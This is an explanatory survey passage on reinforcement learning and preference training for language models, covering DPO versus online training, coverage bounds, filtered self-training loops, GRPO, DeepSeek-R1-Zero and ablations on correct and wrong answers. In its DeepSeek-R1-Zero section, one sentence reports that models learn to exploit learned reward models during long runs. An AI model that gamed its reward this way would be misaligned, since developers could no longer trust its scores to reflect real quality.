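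Redundant data can save computation. Filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, even if the original squares already determine the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this idea by adding the posts from the SFT dataset to the online runs, which nearly tripled the number of training pairs. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. More prompts evidently didn't help much, but the test did not cover sampling new answers to the same prompts while the policy changes.

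Online training may also have had an advantage because reward models make better use of varied data than policies do, and the human comparisons covered summaries from many different models. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with pairs written only by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. If variety explained the advantage, it should have shrunk. Offline DPO on this narrower data reached 56.8%, and a further round of online DPO raised that to 65.2%.

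Reward models might also generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Tajwar and colleagues used a similar idea to explain why online training helps when the best answers lie outside the preference data. Swamy and colleagues measured the likelihood that different models gave to held-out human preferences. At 1.4 billion parameters, a separate reward model scored 0.593, a policy trained as a reward model without a reference model scored 0.567, and a policy trained with DPO scored 0.526. The order was the same when they picked the best of up to 25 new summaries. So the reward model does generalise better, but it was already better on familiar data. All three used the same networks and preferences, so the difference still needs an explanation.

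### Checking may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a gap between generation and verification. For many problems, the rule for recognising a good answer is simpler than the rule for producing one. In their maze example, a learner can work out what a good route is from a few routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but it must know which way to turn in every cell to walk the maze.

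A policy has the same burden at every token. The score it gives to a possible next token has to sum up all the ways in which the answer could go on:

$$Q(x,y_{\le t})=\log\sum_{y'\text{ starting with }y_{\le t}}\exp r(x,y').$$

A reward model only has to learn $r$, the score of a finished answer. DPO writes the reward as a sum of the policy's token log-probabilities, so fitting it to preferences means learning the harder quantity $Q$ from the same limited data. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. On this account, the first stage of online training finds a fairly simple reward model, and the second uses computation to turn it into a policy. The sampling therefore adds no information, but the procedure searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

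Some support comes from experiments that varied the size of the reward model. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote several summaries and a reward model chose among them, a much smaller reward model chose about as well as one the same size as the policy. Making the policy larger helped, but using a reward model larger than the policy brought no clear improvement.

The hypothesis also implies that online training should lose its advantage where writing is no harder than checking. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the first, the summaries were two words long, so there was hardly anything to plan. Offline DPO scored 21.9%, and a further online round scored 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one hidden from the model. A perfect checker would need the hidden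 summaries, and anyone who had them could copy them out. The online round barely changed the score, from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second offline pass raised it slightly to 0.358.

Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. The set of plausible two-word summaries is small, so a fixed dataset probably covers more of it. And a reward model that has to predict how well a summary matches a hidden text may be a bad one, in which case no theory predicts that online training would help. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

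They also expect the gap to vanish with unlimited preference data, which would determine the right next token everywhere. In the 2025 version of the paper, they tested smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset, and the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points. They infer that closing the gap in summarisation would take far more preferences than the dataset has. The hypothesis could also have explained a narrowing gap, so this is a weak test of it. They did not test a stronger prediction, that online training should have a larger advantage on tasks that require long planning, such as extended conversations or work by AI agents.

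One earlier result counts against the view that a separate, simpler reward model is essential. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had DPO-trained models write new answers. They ranked each model's answers by the reward implicit in DPO, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, rather than with a separate reward model, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.02 points for a model based on Zephyr and 9.35 points for one based on Llama-3. Because the ranking came from the policy itself, the equivalence theorem implies that this further training should not have helped.

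Chen and colleagues complicated this by mixing in some of the original human preferences and subtracting a penalty for length. Without the penalty, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones; with it, they were 21 characters shorter. The penalty may therefore account for part of the improvement on a length-corrected benchmark. But Swamy and colleagues saw a similar effect without either addition. Using a DPO model to choose among its own summaries improved the win rate, though using a separate reward model improved it more. A policy can apparently pick out good answers that it doesn't yet write reliably, without a second network. This is consistent with checking an answer being easier than writing one.

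### Answers that the data never mention

A different line of theory starts from the answers that are missing from the dataset. In Xu and colleagues' example, DPO favoured an unrated answer that the reference model never gave, but the same can happen when the reference covers every answer. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The dataset compares only A and B, and A always wins. Consider two policies:

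| Policy | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | DPO loss at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.595 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 20 | 0.554 |

DPO's loss is lower for the second policy, because the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. But most people would choose the first policy, which gives the winning answer, A, four times in five, whereas the second usually gives C, which nobody has rated. If A won only some of the comparisons, the data would fix the ratio at a finite value, but they still wouldn't determine the probability of C.

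A trainer who samples from the second policy sees C almost at once. About 32% of sampled pairs would contain one A and one C, and if the reward model scores C below A, each such pair lowers the probability of C. The KL penalty alone would do little to correct the policy, because the divergence from the reference is 0.54 for the second policy and 0.46 for the first, so with $\beta=0.1$ the penalties differ by less than 0.01. The correction must come from the reward model, which was not trained on any ratings of C either and must score it by its resemblance to A and B. If it wrongly scores C highest, sampling makes the policy worse. The coverage account therefore depends on the reward model generalising better than the policy, which Swamy and colleagues tried to explain.

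Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give the general theory. They assume that the reference model wrote the dataset's answers, and they define two kinds of coverage. Global coverage means that no policy whatsoever gives any answer more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times the probability that the reference gives it:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

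Local coverage asks the same only of policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$, and its constant $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}$ is never larger. Let $J$ be the expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on answers that the reference would write. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit one. Song and colleagues prove that

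$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RL}})=O\big(C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

A small reward error on familiar answers limits how far DPO and online reinforcement learning can fall short of the best policy. The limit for DPO depends on how well the reference policy covers all possible policies, while the limit for online reinforcement learning depends only on how well the reference policy covers those close to it.

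Online training stays near the reference because its rewards are bounded, unlike DPO's implicit reward. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, no policy can beat the reference by more than $2R'$ in expected reward. A policy whose penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ exceeded $2R'$ would score lower on the training objective than the reference itself, so the optimum satisfies $\mathrm{KL}\le 2R'/\beta$.

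Song and colleagues also show that global coverage is necessary for DPO. Xu and colleagues' example relied on preferences without noise, which imply unbounded rewards. In the new proof, the rewards are bounded, and DPO underestimates the rewards of the two answers that the reference covers by only a small amount, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The probabilities of these two answers then add up to $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ instead of 1, and the remainder goes to a third answer that the reference never gives. With $\sqrt{\varepsilon}=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, that remainder is about 10%, and the KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

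For real language models, neither bound is very informative about actual performance. A model gives every answer some probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite, but it is at least as large as the number of possible answers. For 53-token summaries and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that number is about $10^{249}$. The local constant can also grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, and their result is useful only if the constant is moderate.

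HyPO adds a KL penalty to DPO and computes it on fresh samples from the current policy. Neither people nor a reward model label these samples, so they add no information about preferences. On the Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for Pythia 1.4B and from 44.4% to 50.5% for Pythia 2.8B, and it kept the models much closer to the reference model. PPO still did better than HyPO.

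Swamy and colleagues think the remaining gap with PPO shows that weak regularisation is only part of the explanation. They add that their online and offline runs differed in quality although both used DPO's regularisation. This second argument is less convincing, because DPO compares the policy with the reference only on the answers in its training pairs. When the policy generates those answers itself, as in online training, the same formula restrains it on the kind of answers it actually produces.

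### Coverage that improves with each round

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the reference model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse how it changes when the model being trained generates the data. In each round of their algorithm, the current model generates $n$ pairs of answers, an oracle labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to those pairs, always using the starting model $\pi_0$ as the reference. The first batch is only moderately informative, but training on it moves the policy closer to the target. The new policy then generates more relevant answers, which makes the next batch more informative.

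The proof assumes that the oracle's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that every policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and answer. Training therefore changes only the weights $\theta$, while a real network also changes its features. The target policy must itself have this form, with weights $\theta^*$ within a distance $R$ of zero, and its answers must vary in every feature. Finally, coverage must change fairly smoothly with distance from the target. Here $C(r)$ measures how much better the target's own answers would reveal the features than answers from the worst policy within a distance $r$ of it.

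If $r_k$ bounds the distance from the target after round $k$, the next bound satisfies $r_{k+1}^2\propto C(r_k)/n$. Once $n$ exceeds a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor $\eta<1$ in every round. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the result after $K$ rounds is

$$\|\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\|^2\lesssim\max\big(R^2/n,\;R^2\eta^{2K}\big).$$

With $\eta=0.5$, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold, unless it first reaches the floor $R^2/n$ set by the batch size.

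Kim and colleagues also prove that any learner whose pairs all come from $\pi_0$ has a worst-case error of at least order $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, such a learner needs about $C(R)/\epsilon^2$ pairs, whereas on-policy DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C(R)\ln(R/\epsilon)$. For $C(R)=10{,}000$, $R=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, again ignoring constants, the first learner needs a million pairs and on-policy DPO needs 46,000. The exponential improvement is from round to round. Both learners still need on the order of $C(R)$ pairs before they can learn anything reliable, because their first batch comes from $\pi_0$.

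In this theory, a fixed distribution can also help provide good coverage. Kim and colleagues construct one over prompts and answers that spreads its samples efficiently over all the features. If half the data comes from this distribution and half from the current policy, two rounds are enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on $C(R)$. The developer can prepare the fixed half before training starts. This suggests that the advantage comes mainly from coverage, and that the model's own samples are a convenient way to get it.

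In the experiments, a reward model replaced the exact oracle. Pythia 1.4B was trained to summarise with five rounds of on-policy DPO, and a second copy was trained with five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model achieved clearly higher win rates, while the second copy's win rate levelled off early and declined after the first pass. On general conversation with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three passes of off-policy DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its three rounds.

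The steady gains are consistent with the theory, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure coverage in these models. The on-policy model in the summarisation runs also trained on five times as many pairs, so the runs differed in the number of distinct answers too. The theorem doesn't solve the puzzle that Swamy and colleagues posed, because it assumes an oracle that supplies new, correct labels in every round. If a reward model fitted to old preferences replaces the oracle, the policy converges to the reward model's preferences, including its errors.

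### When the checker supplies new facts

With a true verifier, the information argument against sampling no longer applies, because the verifier gives each new attempt a label that isn't in the fixed dataset, and no reward model has to guess it. In mathematics, the answer key exists from the start, but a learner limited to old samples can't use it to check new solutions. Swamy and colleagues extend their equivalence argument to reward models learned from a verifier's 0-or-1 labels, but not to policies that can query the verifier directly.

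Checking a model's answer gives more information when the result is harder to predict. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, one check yields about 0.81 bits of information. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, one check yields only 0.08 bits, because nearly every check just confirms that the model still fails.

When a program checks the answers, there is no checker to learn, so training has the advantage of checking over writing from the start. In Song and colleagues' bound for online training, the reward error is then zero for whatever property the program tests, which makes the whole bound zero however poor the coverage. But the theorem assumes that the optimiser finds the best policy, and an optimiser that learns from samples can do that only if good answers appear among them. Kim and colleagues' result requires a large enough first batch for the same reason. Poor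 coverage no longer misleads the learner about which answers are good, but it can still keep those answers out of the samples, and whether training overcomes that depends heavily on the base model.

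## From filtered self-training to reinforcement learning on checked answers, 2022 to early 2025

By 2022 researchers were already training models on the models' own checked answers. At first most of them filtered the answers and ran SFT on the ones that passed, without PPO or any similar algorithm. Scores from 2022 to 2024 are still useful for comparing methods that started from the same model, but current models score far higher.

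### Loops that keep only correct answers

Many datasets contain questions and final answers but no reasoning in between. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write the missing reasoning. They showed it about ten worked examples and had it write one chain of reasoning per question. They kept the chains that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them. The fine-tuned model then wrote the next set of chains, and they repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising.

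STaR is close to a policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1, in which wrong answers also contribute nothing. It differs in that it decodes greedily, which gives the model's most likely answer instead of a random sample, and makes many updates on the same batch.

The loop stalls when the model stops solving new training problems. For each failure, Zelikman and colleagues therefore put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and asked for the reasoning again. If the new attempt reached the answer, they trained on it with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, GPT-J scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, compared with 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the loop without hints raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1%, and hints added only 0.6 points. The loop depends on what the model can already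 do, most clearly in addition, where GPT-J without hints generally stayed poor at adding numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. With the older GPT-2, the loop failed even on arithmetic.

A random guess on a five-choice question passes the filter a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature made the final models worse, because more of the correct answers came with bad reasoning.

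RFT, from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), samples many solutions per problem and keeps correct ones that differ in the form or order of their equations. In one example, all the kept solutions reach the answer 10, some in two steps and others in one.

ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023, works with graded rewards. After each round of sampling it fine-tunes several times, and each time it raises the score an answer needs to stay in the training set. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified it for answers that are either right or wrong and called the result ReST-EM:

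| Loop | Answers sampled | Kept for training | Discarded | Fine-tuning starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One per problem, plus one with a hint after a failure | Correct reasoning, with any hint removed | Attempts that fail even with the hint | The original model, every round |
| RFT | Many per problem, once | Correct solutions that differ in their calculations | Wrong answers and near-duplicates | One round only |
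| ReST | Many, in several rounds | Answers above a rising score, plus human-written ones | Answers below the score | The previous round's model |
| ReST-EM | 32 per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem, in several rounds | Up to 10 correct solutions per problem | Wrong answers and surplus correct ones | The original model, every round |

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard method in statistics that alternates between two steps. With the current model $\pi_t$ fixed, the ideal training distribution is

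$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{r(x,y)\,\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}r(x,y')\,\pi_t(y'\mid x)},$$

which is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. SFT then fits the model to $q$. If the fit were perfect, a single round would solve every problem that the model ever gets right, and the relative odds of two correct solutions would stay the same. Further rounds help because real sampling is finite and training on some problems improves the model on others. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time gives at least one success in 32 attempts with a probability of about 28%. If the first round raises its success rate to 5%, that probability becomes 81%.

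Singh and colleagues tested whether the extra rounds helped. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a large PaLM 2 model scored 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples from the original model. The difference favours fresh samples, but it is only 1.6 points, and they did not repeat the runs. In another experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000, which they attributed to variation between runs. On APPS, the programming benchmark, a second round lowered the test score, probably because the model overfit a small set of problems.

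They also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human-written ones, using one solution from each source for each of about 5,000 questions. The model learned more from its own solutions, possibly because they were closer to what it would normally write.

### Expert iteration against PPO

Expert iteration is the older, general name for repeatedly collecting good answers and training a model to imitate them. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with PPO on Llama-2 models. In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote 96 solutions per question, and SFT then restarted from the pretrained model using the distinct correct solutions. PPO sampled 1,024 solutions at a time, four per question. The figures below show the percentage of problems each model solved with its most likely answer.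 In these results, PPO was rewarded only for correctness. SVAMP is another set of word problems.

| Test and starting model (2024) | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B after SFT | 41 | 48 | 44 |
| GSM8K, 13B after SFT | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| GSM8K, 7B pretrained only | 5 | 31 | 32 |
| GSM8K, 13B pretrained only | 3 | 40 | 41 |
| SVAMP, 7B pretrained only | 6 | 58 | 44 |
| SVAMP, 13B pretrained only | 5 | 69 | 51 |

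Expert iteration won four of the six comparisons and lost the other two by a point. Starting from the SFT models, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 sampled answers and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many, but both took about a day to train. On GSM8K, reducing the samples per question from 96 to 4 brought expert iteration's total number of samples down to PPO's but lowered its accuracy by a few points. Extra rewards for intermediate steps did not help PPO.

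This made reinforcement learning look unnecessary. Expert iteration needed only a sampler, a checker and the SFT code that every laboratory already had, whereas PPO needed a large value network, a KL penalty and careful tuning to avoid collapse. Havrilla and colleagues thought the methods performed similarly because none of them explored much. Given 96 attempts, most models of the same size solved about the same problems. The 7B model's pass@96 was 76% after only half the usual SFT, and PPO or expert iteration raised it to at most 81%. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that this was not a significant improvement over light SFT. That conclusion seems a little strong, given a gap of up to five points on 1,319 test problems.

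The experiment is weaker evidence about on-policy sampling than about PPO, because expert iteration also trains on new answers from the updated model. PPO wasn't strictly on-policy here, since it made 16 updates before sampling again (four passes over each batch of 1,024 answers, in minibatches of 256). It also trained only low-rank additions to the weights (LoRA), which helped keep training stable. Later comparisons of RFT with GRPO controlled more of these details.

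### Online training pulls ahead

A month earlier, *DeepSeekMath* had reported evidence to the contrary. Its team further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model with RFT, online RFT and GRPO. RFT and online RFT performed similarly early in training, when the current model still resembled the starting model, but online RFT later did clearly better on both GSM8K and MATH. The two methods differ only in whether the samples come from the starting model or the current one, so this is fairly direct evidence that fresh samples matter with a true checker, at least for one small model.

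GRPO did even better than online RFT. *DeepSeekMath* attributed this to how GRPO weights sampled answers, reinforcing some correct ones more than others and making wrong ones less likely. But GRPO scored answers with a learned reward model, while online RFT used a plain correctness check, so the two methods differed in their reward signal as well as their weights. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7%.

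OpenAI's o1 did much more to change opinions. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school math competition, with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, and its plots showed accuracy rising with both more training and more thinking time per problem. The company did not publish the algorithm or any comparison with filtered SFT, so outsiders could not tell which part of the method produced the improvement.

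Two months later the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models and training recipes. Its developers gave RLVR its name and used it as the last training stage, after SFT and DPO. They ran PPO on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Most of the improvement came from the earlier stages, and RLVR added a few points at most. Tülu 3 made the method easy to copy, but it didn't show that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning by itself.

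### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek provided that demonstration in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* later that year, Guo, Yang and colleagues skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. A short instruction told the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. Programs computed the whole reward, one part for correctness and the other for using the tags. DeepSeek left out learned reward models because it had found that the model being trained learns to exploit them during long runs.

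According to the *Nature* version, the loop went as follows:

1. The current model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 questions, 8,192 answers in all.
2. The programs scored them, and GRPO compared each answer with the other 15 for the same question.
3. The trainer split the answers into 16 batches of 512 and made one update on each.
4. The updated model wrote the next 8,192 answers.

The last update in each cycle therefore used answers from a model 15 updates old, so R1-Zero's training was close to on-policy but not strictly on-policy. The run lasted 10,400 updates and used about 5.3 million answers, nearly 90 times as many as PPO had needed to reach its best score in Havrilla and colleagues' runs. Scale may explain part of the difference between the two results.

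R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January preprint, or to 77.9% according to the *Nature* version. The higher score means it went from solving about 5 of the 30 problems on that year's two exams to solving about 23. During training, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands. It increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches when one failed, although nobody had shown it a long solution to imitate.

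A bias in GRPO could also have lengthened some of R1-Zero's answers, though it wouldn't explain the rise in accuracy. In its usual form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 then carries a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, a talk on reasoning models, lists averaging over all tokens in the batch as a later remedy.

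R1-Zero showed that reinforcement learning with a checker is enough to get strong reasoning from a strong pretrained model, but without a matched offline baseline, it did not show that reinforcement learning is necessary. Such a baseline would have been SFT on the correct answers among about 5 million sampled from the same pretrained model on the same questions. A second baseline could have been iterated RFT with the same budget. Without these comparisons, one cannot tell how much of the gain came from fresh samples, from the negative weights on wrong answers, or from the number of attempts. The report's smaller models, which DeepSeek trained by SFT on R1's answers, don't settle this because their training text came from a stronger model.

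### How early a model can learn from its own answers

The pretrained model also matters. GPT-2 couldn't start STaR's loop, and V3-Base already solved almost a sixth of the AIME problems. Lambert reports that, according to several sources, this kind of training only became viable with models from about 2024 onwards.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, looked for that threshold inside a single pretraining run. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. From each copy they ran three pipelines:

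- GRPO alone, with 32 answers per question and a reward for the final result.
- SFT alone, on one written solution per question.
- SFT followed by GRPO on the same questions, the standard order.

Each training run continued until the model stopped improving. On GSM8K-style problems, GRPO raised accuracy from about 2% to about 18% in a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the usual recommendation for its size. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone beat SFT alone at pass@1 and matched the standard pipeline, although it used no written solutions.

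The 18% is a favourable figure. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens the outcome depended heavily on the random seed, and *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a blog post on an earlier version of the study, reports that the team ran four seeds for these copies and published the best result. At 4 billion tokens, a good and a bad seed had nearly identical rewards on the training questions, but on held-out questions the bad seed's average reward reached only 0.1, which is the credit for correct formatting. The model trained with that seed had apparently learned something specific to the training set. This model could therefore learn from its own samples from 4 billion tokens, but did so reliably only from about 10 billion.

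The comparison with SFT also depends on the number of written solutions per question. The model's own attempts could replace one written solution, but not the full set in the dataset, which averages 23 varied solutions per question. When Bansal and colleagues used the full set, SFT alone beat GRPO at pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by GRPO was best at pass@1.

Applying GRPO directly to a pretrained copy of the model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas applying it after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, SFT lowered the model's scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while GRPO barely lowered them.

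GRPO alone added 5 to 10 points on MATH but never matched the standard pipeline. Drawing more answers per question seems unlikely to close the gap. In a separate test on grade-school questions that a 1-billion-parameter model solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts, drawing 5 answers per question led to similar accuracy as drawing 64, and used less compute. Pretraining a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, raised the starting score but did not increase the gain from GRPO.

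Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining substantially increased the gain from GRPO, and GRPO alone now matched SFT on MATH. Bansal and colleagues conclude that pretraining data matters more here than model size. However, the added text included more than a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model had already been trained on demonstrations before reinforcement learning began.

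## Filtered fine-tuning against GRPO with the same checker

From April 2025 on, other groups ran smaller versions of the comparison that R1-Zero lacked. They tested a filtered method with the same problems and checker as GRPO and measured how much of GRPO's gain it did not match.

### A small gap when the samples are fresh

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT, the iterated form of RFT, made several updates on each batch, so by the end of an iteration the samples came from a slightly older version of the model. RAFT++ corrects for this with the probability ratio and clipping that GRPO uses. Reinforce, the plain policy gradient, used the same correction but no group average, and weighted every correct answer +1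 and every wrong answer −1.

The scores below are average accuracies (%) on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

| Method | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes, in pairs | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
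| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

On the Qwen model, RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement and RAFT++ more than 99%. Correcting for slightly old samples with a clipped importance ratio raised RAFT's score by 3.8 points. The other differences between RAFT++ and GRPO, including GRPO's use of wrong answers, added only 0.2 points. Using the ratio without clipping made RAFT worse, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to rare but very large updates.

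*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on five benchmarks. With the 7B model, RAFT++ averaged 49.06% and GRPO 49.07%. With a 1.5B model from the same family, the scores were 36.4% and 38.1%, respectively. The two papers share some authors, so this isn't an independent replication.

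### Why training on correct answers starts fast and then slows

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed around iteration 100, and GRPO later overtook it. The RAFT++ model's entropy also fell much more quickly. Xiong and colleagues infer that a low-entropy model tries fewer lines of reasoning, so it finds fewer new solutions to learn from.

Xiong and colleagues tested a remedy by raising the clip's upper limit from the usual 1.2 to 1.28 and keeping the lower limit at 0.8. Under the usual limit, a rare token with a probability of 1% can only reach about 1.2% before its gradient vanishes. With the looser clip, the LLaMA model kept more of its entropy and RAFT++ earned higher rewards late in training. This supports their explanation and suggests that training on wrong answers is not the only way to keep a model's answers varied.

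### Prompts with only wrong answers

Reinforce did worse than RAFT++ on both models, although it used more of the data. Xiong and colleagues traced the problem to prompts where all four sampled answers are wrong. GRPO gives these answers zero weight, but Reinforce gives each one a weight of −1.

If the model can never solve a problem, every answer it might write earns the same reward, so the gradient is zero on average. But four samples are too few to average out, so the update pushes the model away from the four answers it happened to write and towards others that are just as wrong. Such updates are pure noise, and a hard problem set produces many of them.

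Xiong and colleagues ran an ablation on the LLaMA model, starting from Reinforce. Training reward improved greatly when they removed prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong, but little when they removed only those whose answers were all correct. Removing both kinds kept entropy steadier and gave slightly higher rewards than removing only the all-wrong prompts. This variant, called Reinforce-Rej, averaged 56.4% on the Qwen model and 28.5% on the LLaMA model, about the same as GRPO. Also dividing the rewards by their standard deviation brought almost no further improvement.

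Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO works well because it discards bad prompts, but one of their variants does not fit this explanation well. The variant subtracts the group's mean reward, which also sets every advantage to zero when all the sampled answers to a prompt are wrong. Yet it did not raise the training reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point. If the zeros were all that mattered, this variant should have improved too. The ablation shows that dropping all-wrong prompts improves Reinforce with rewards of +1 and −1, but it is weaker evidence about why GRPO works.

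### Learning from wrong answers alone

A group of answers that are all wrong can do damage, but wrong answers also seem to help a model keep exploring. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight fresh answers per problem. One run updated only on the correct answers and another only on the wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of MATH test problems solved.

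| Training | One attempt | At least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

The wrong-only run came within a point of GRPO on a single attempt, although it never directly reinforced a correct answer. The correct-only run did almost as well on one attempt but lost 5.7 points with 256 attempts, a sign that its answers had become less varied. Its entropy fell quickly, as RAFT++'s did, while the wrong-only run's stayed close to the base model's.

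Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by looking at single tokens. Reinforcing a sampled token lowers the logits of all the alternatives, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. Penalising a sampled token raises the alternatives' logits, with the largest increases for those that were already more probable. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, training only on wrong answers makes no further updates on it.

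This describes individual updates well, but it can't be the whole story. Written as exact objectives, the two halves are almost the same thing:

$$L_{\text{correct}}=-P_\theta(\text{correct}),\qquad L_{\text{wrong}}=P_\theta(\text{wrong})=1-P_\theta(\text{correct}).$$

The two objectives differ by a constant, so their gradients are identical. With unlimited fresh samples and no clipping or averaging over tokens, both runs would make the same updates. The difference in their results must therefore come from using eight samples at a time, reusing each batch for several updates, and details such as averaging over fewer answers.

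The small samples probably matter a good deal. On a problem that the model always solves, the wrong-only run makes no update, while the correct-only run keeps reinforcing whichever solutions happen to be sampled. If two solutions are equally good and one appears five times out of eight, it gets more reinforcement, and these chance differences can accumulate until the other solution has nearly disappeared.

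Learning from mistakes requires a model that already puts a fair amount of probability on good answers. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off. The wrong-only run raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% that the untrained model reaches in thinking mode, while the correct-only run did not improve it. The model already had the ability, and penalizing wrong answers let it use that ability with thinking mode off. Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted version for models that start out this strong.

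Models also learn more from some wrong answers than from others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random errors, and it trains a separate model to write plausible wrong answers. With a checker that returns only right or wrong, a solution with one mistake in the last line gets the same weight as a random error.

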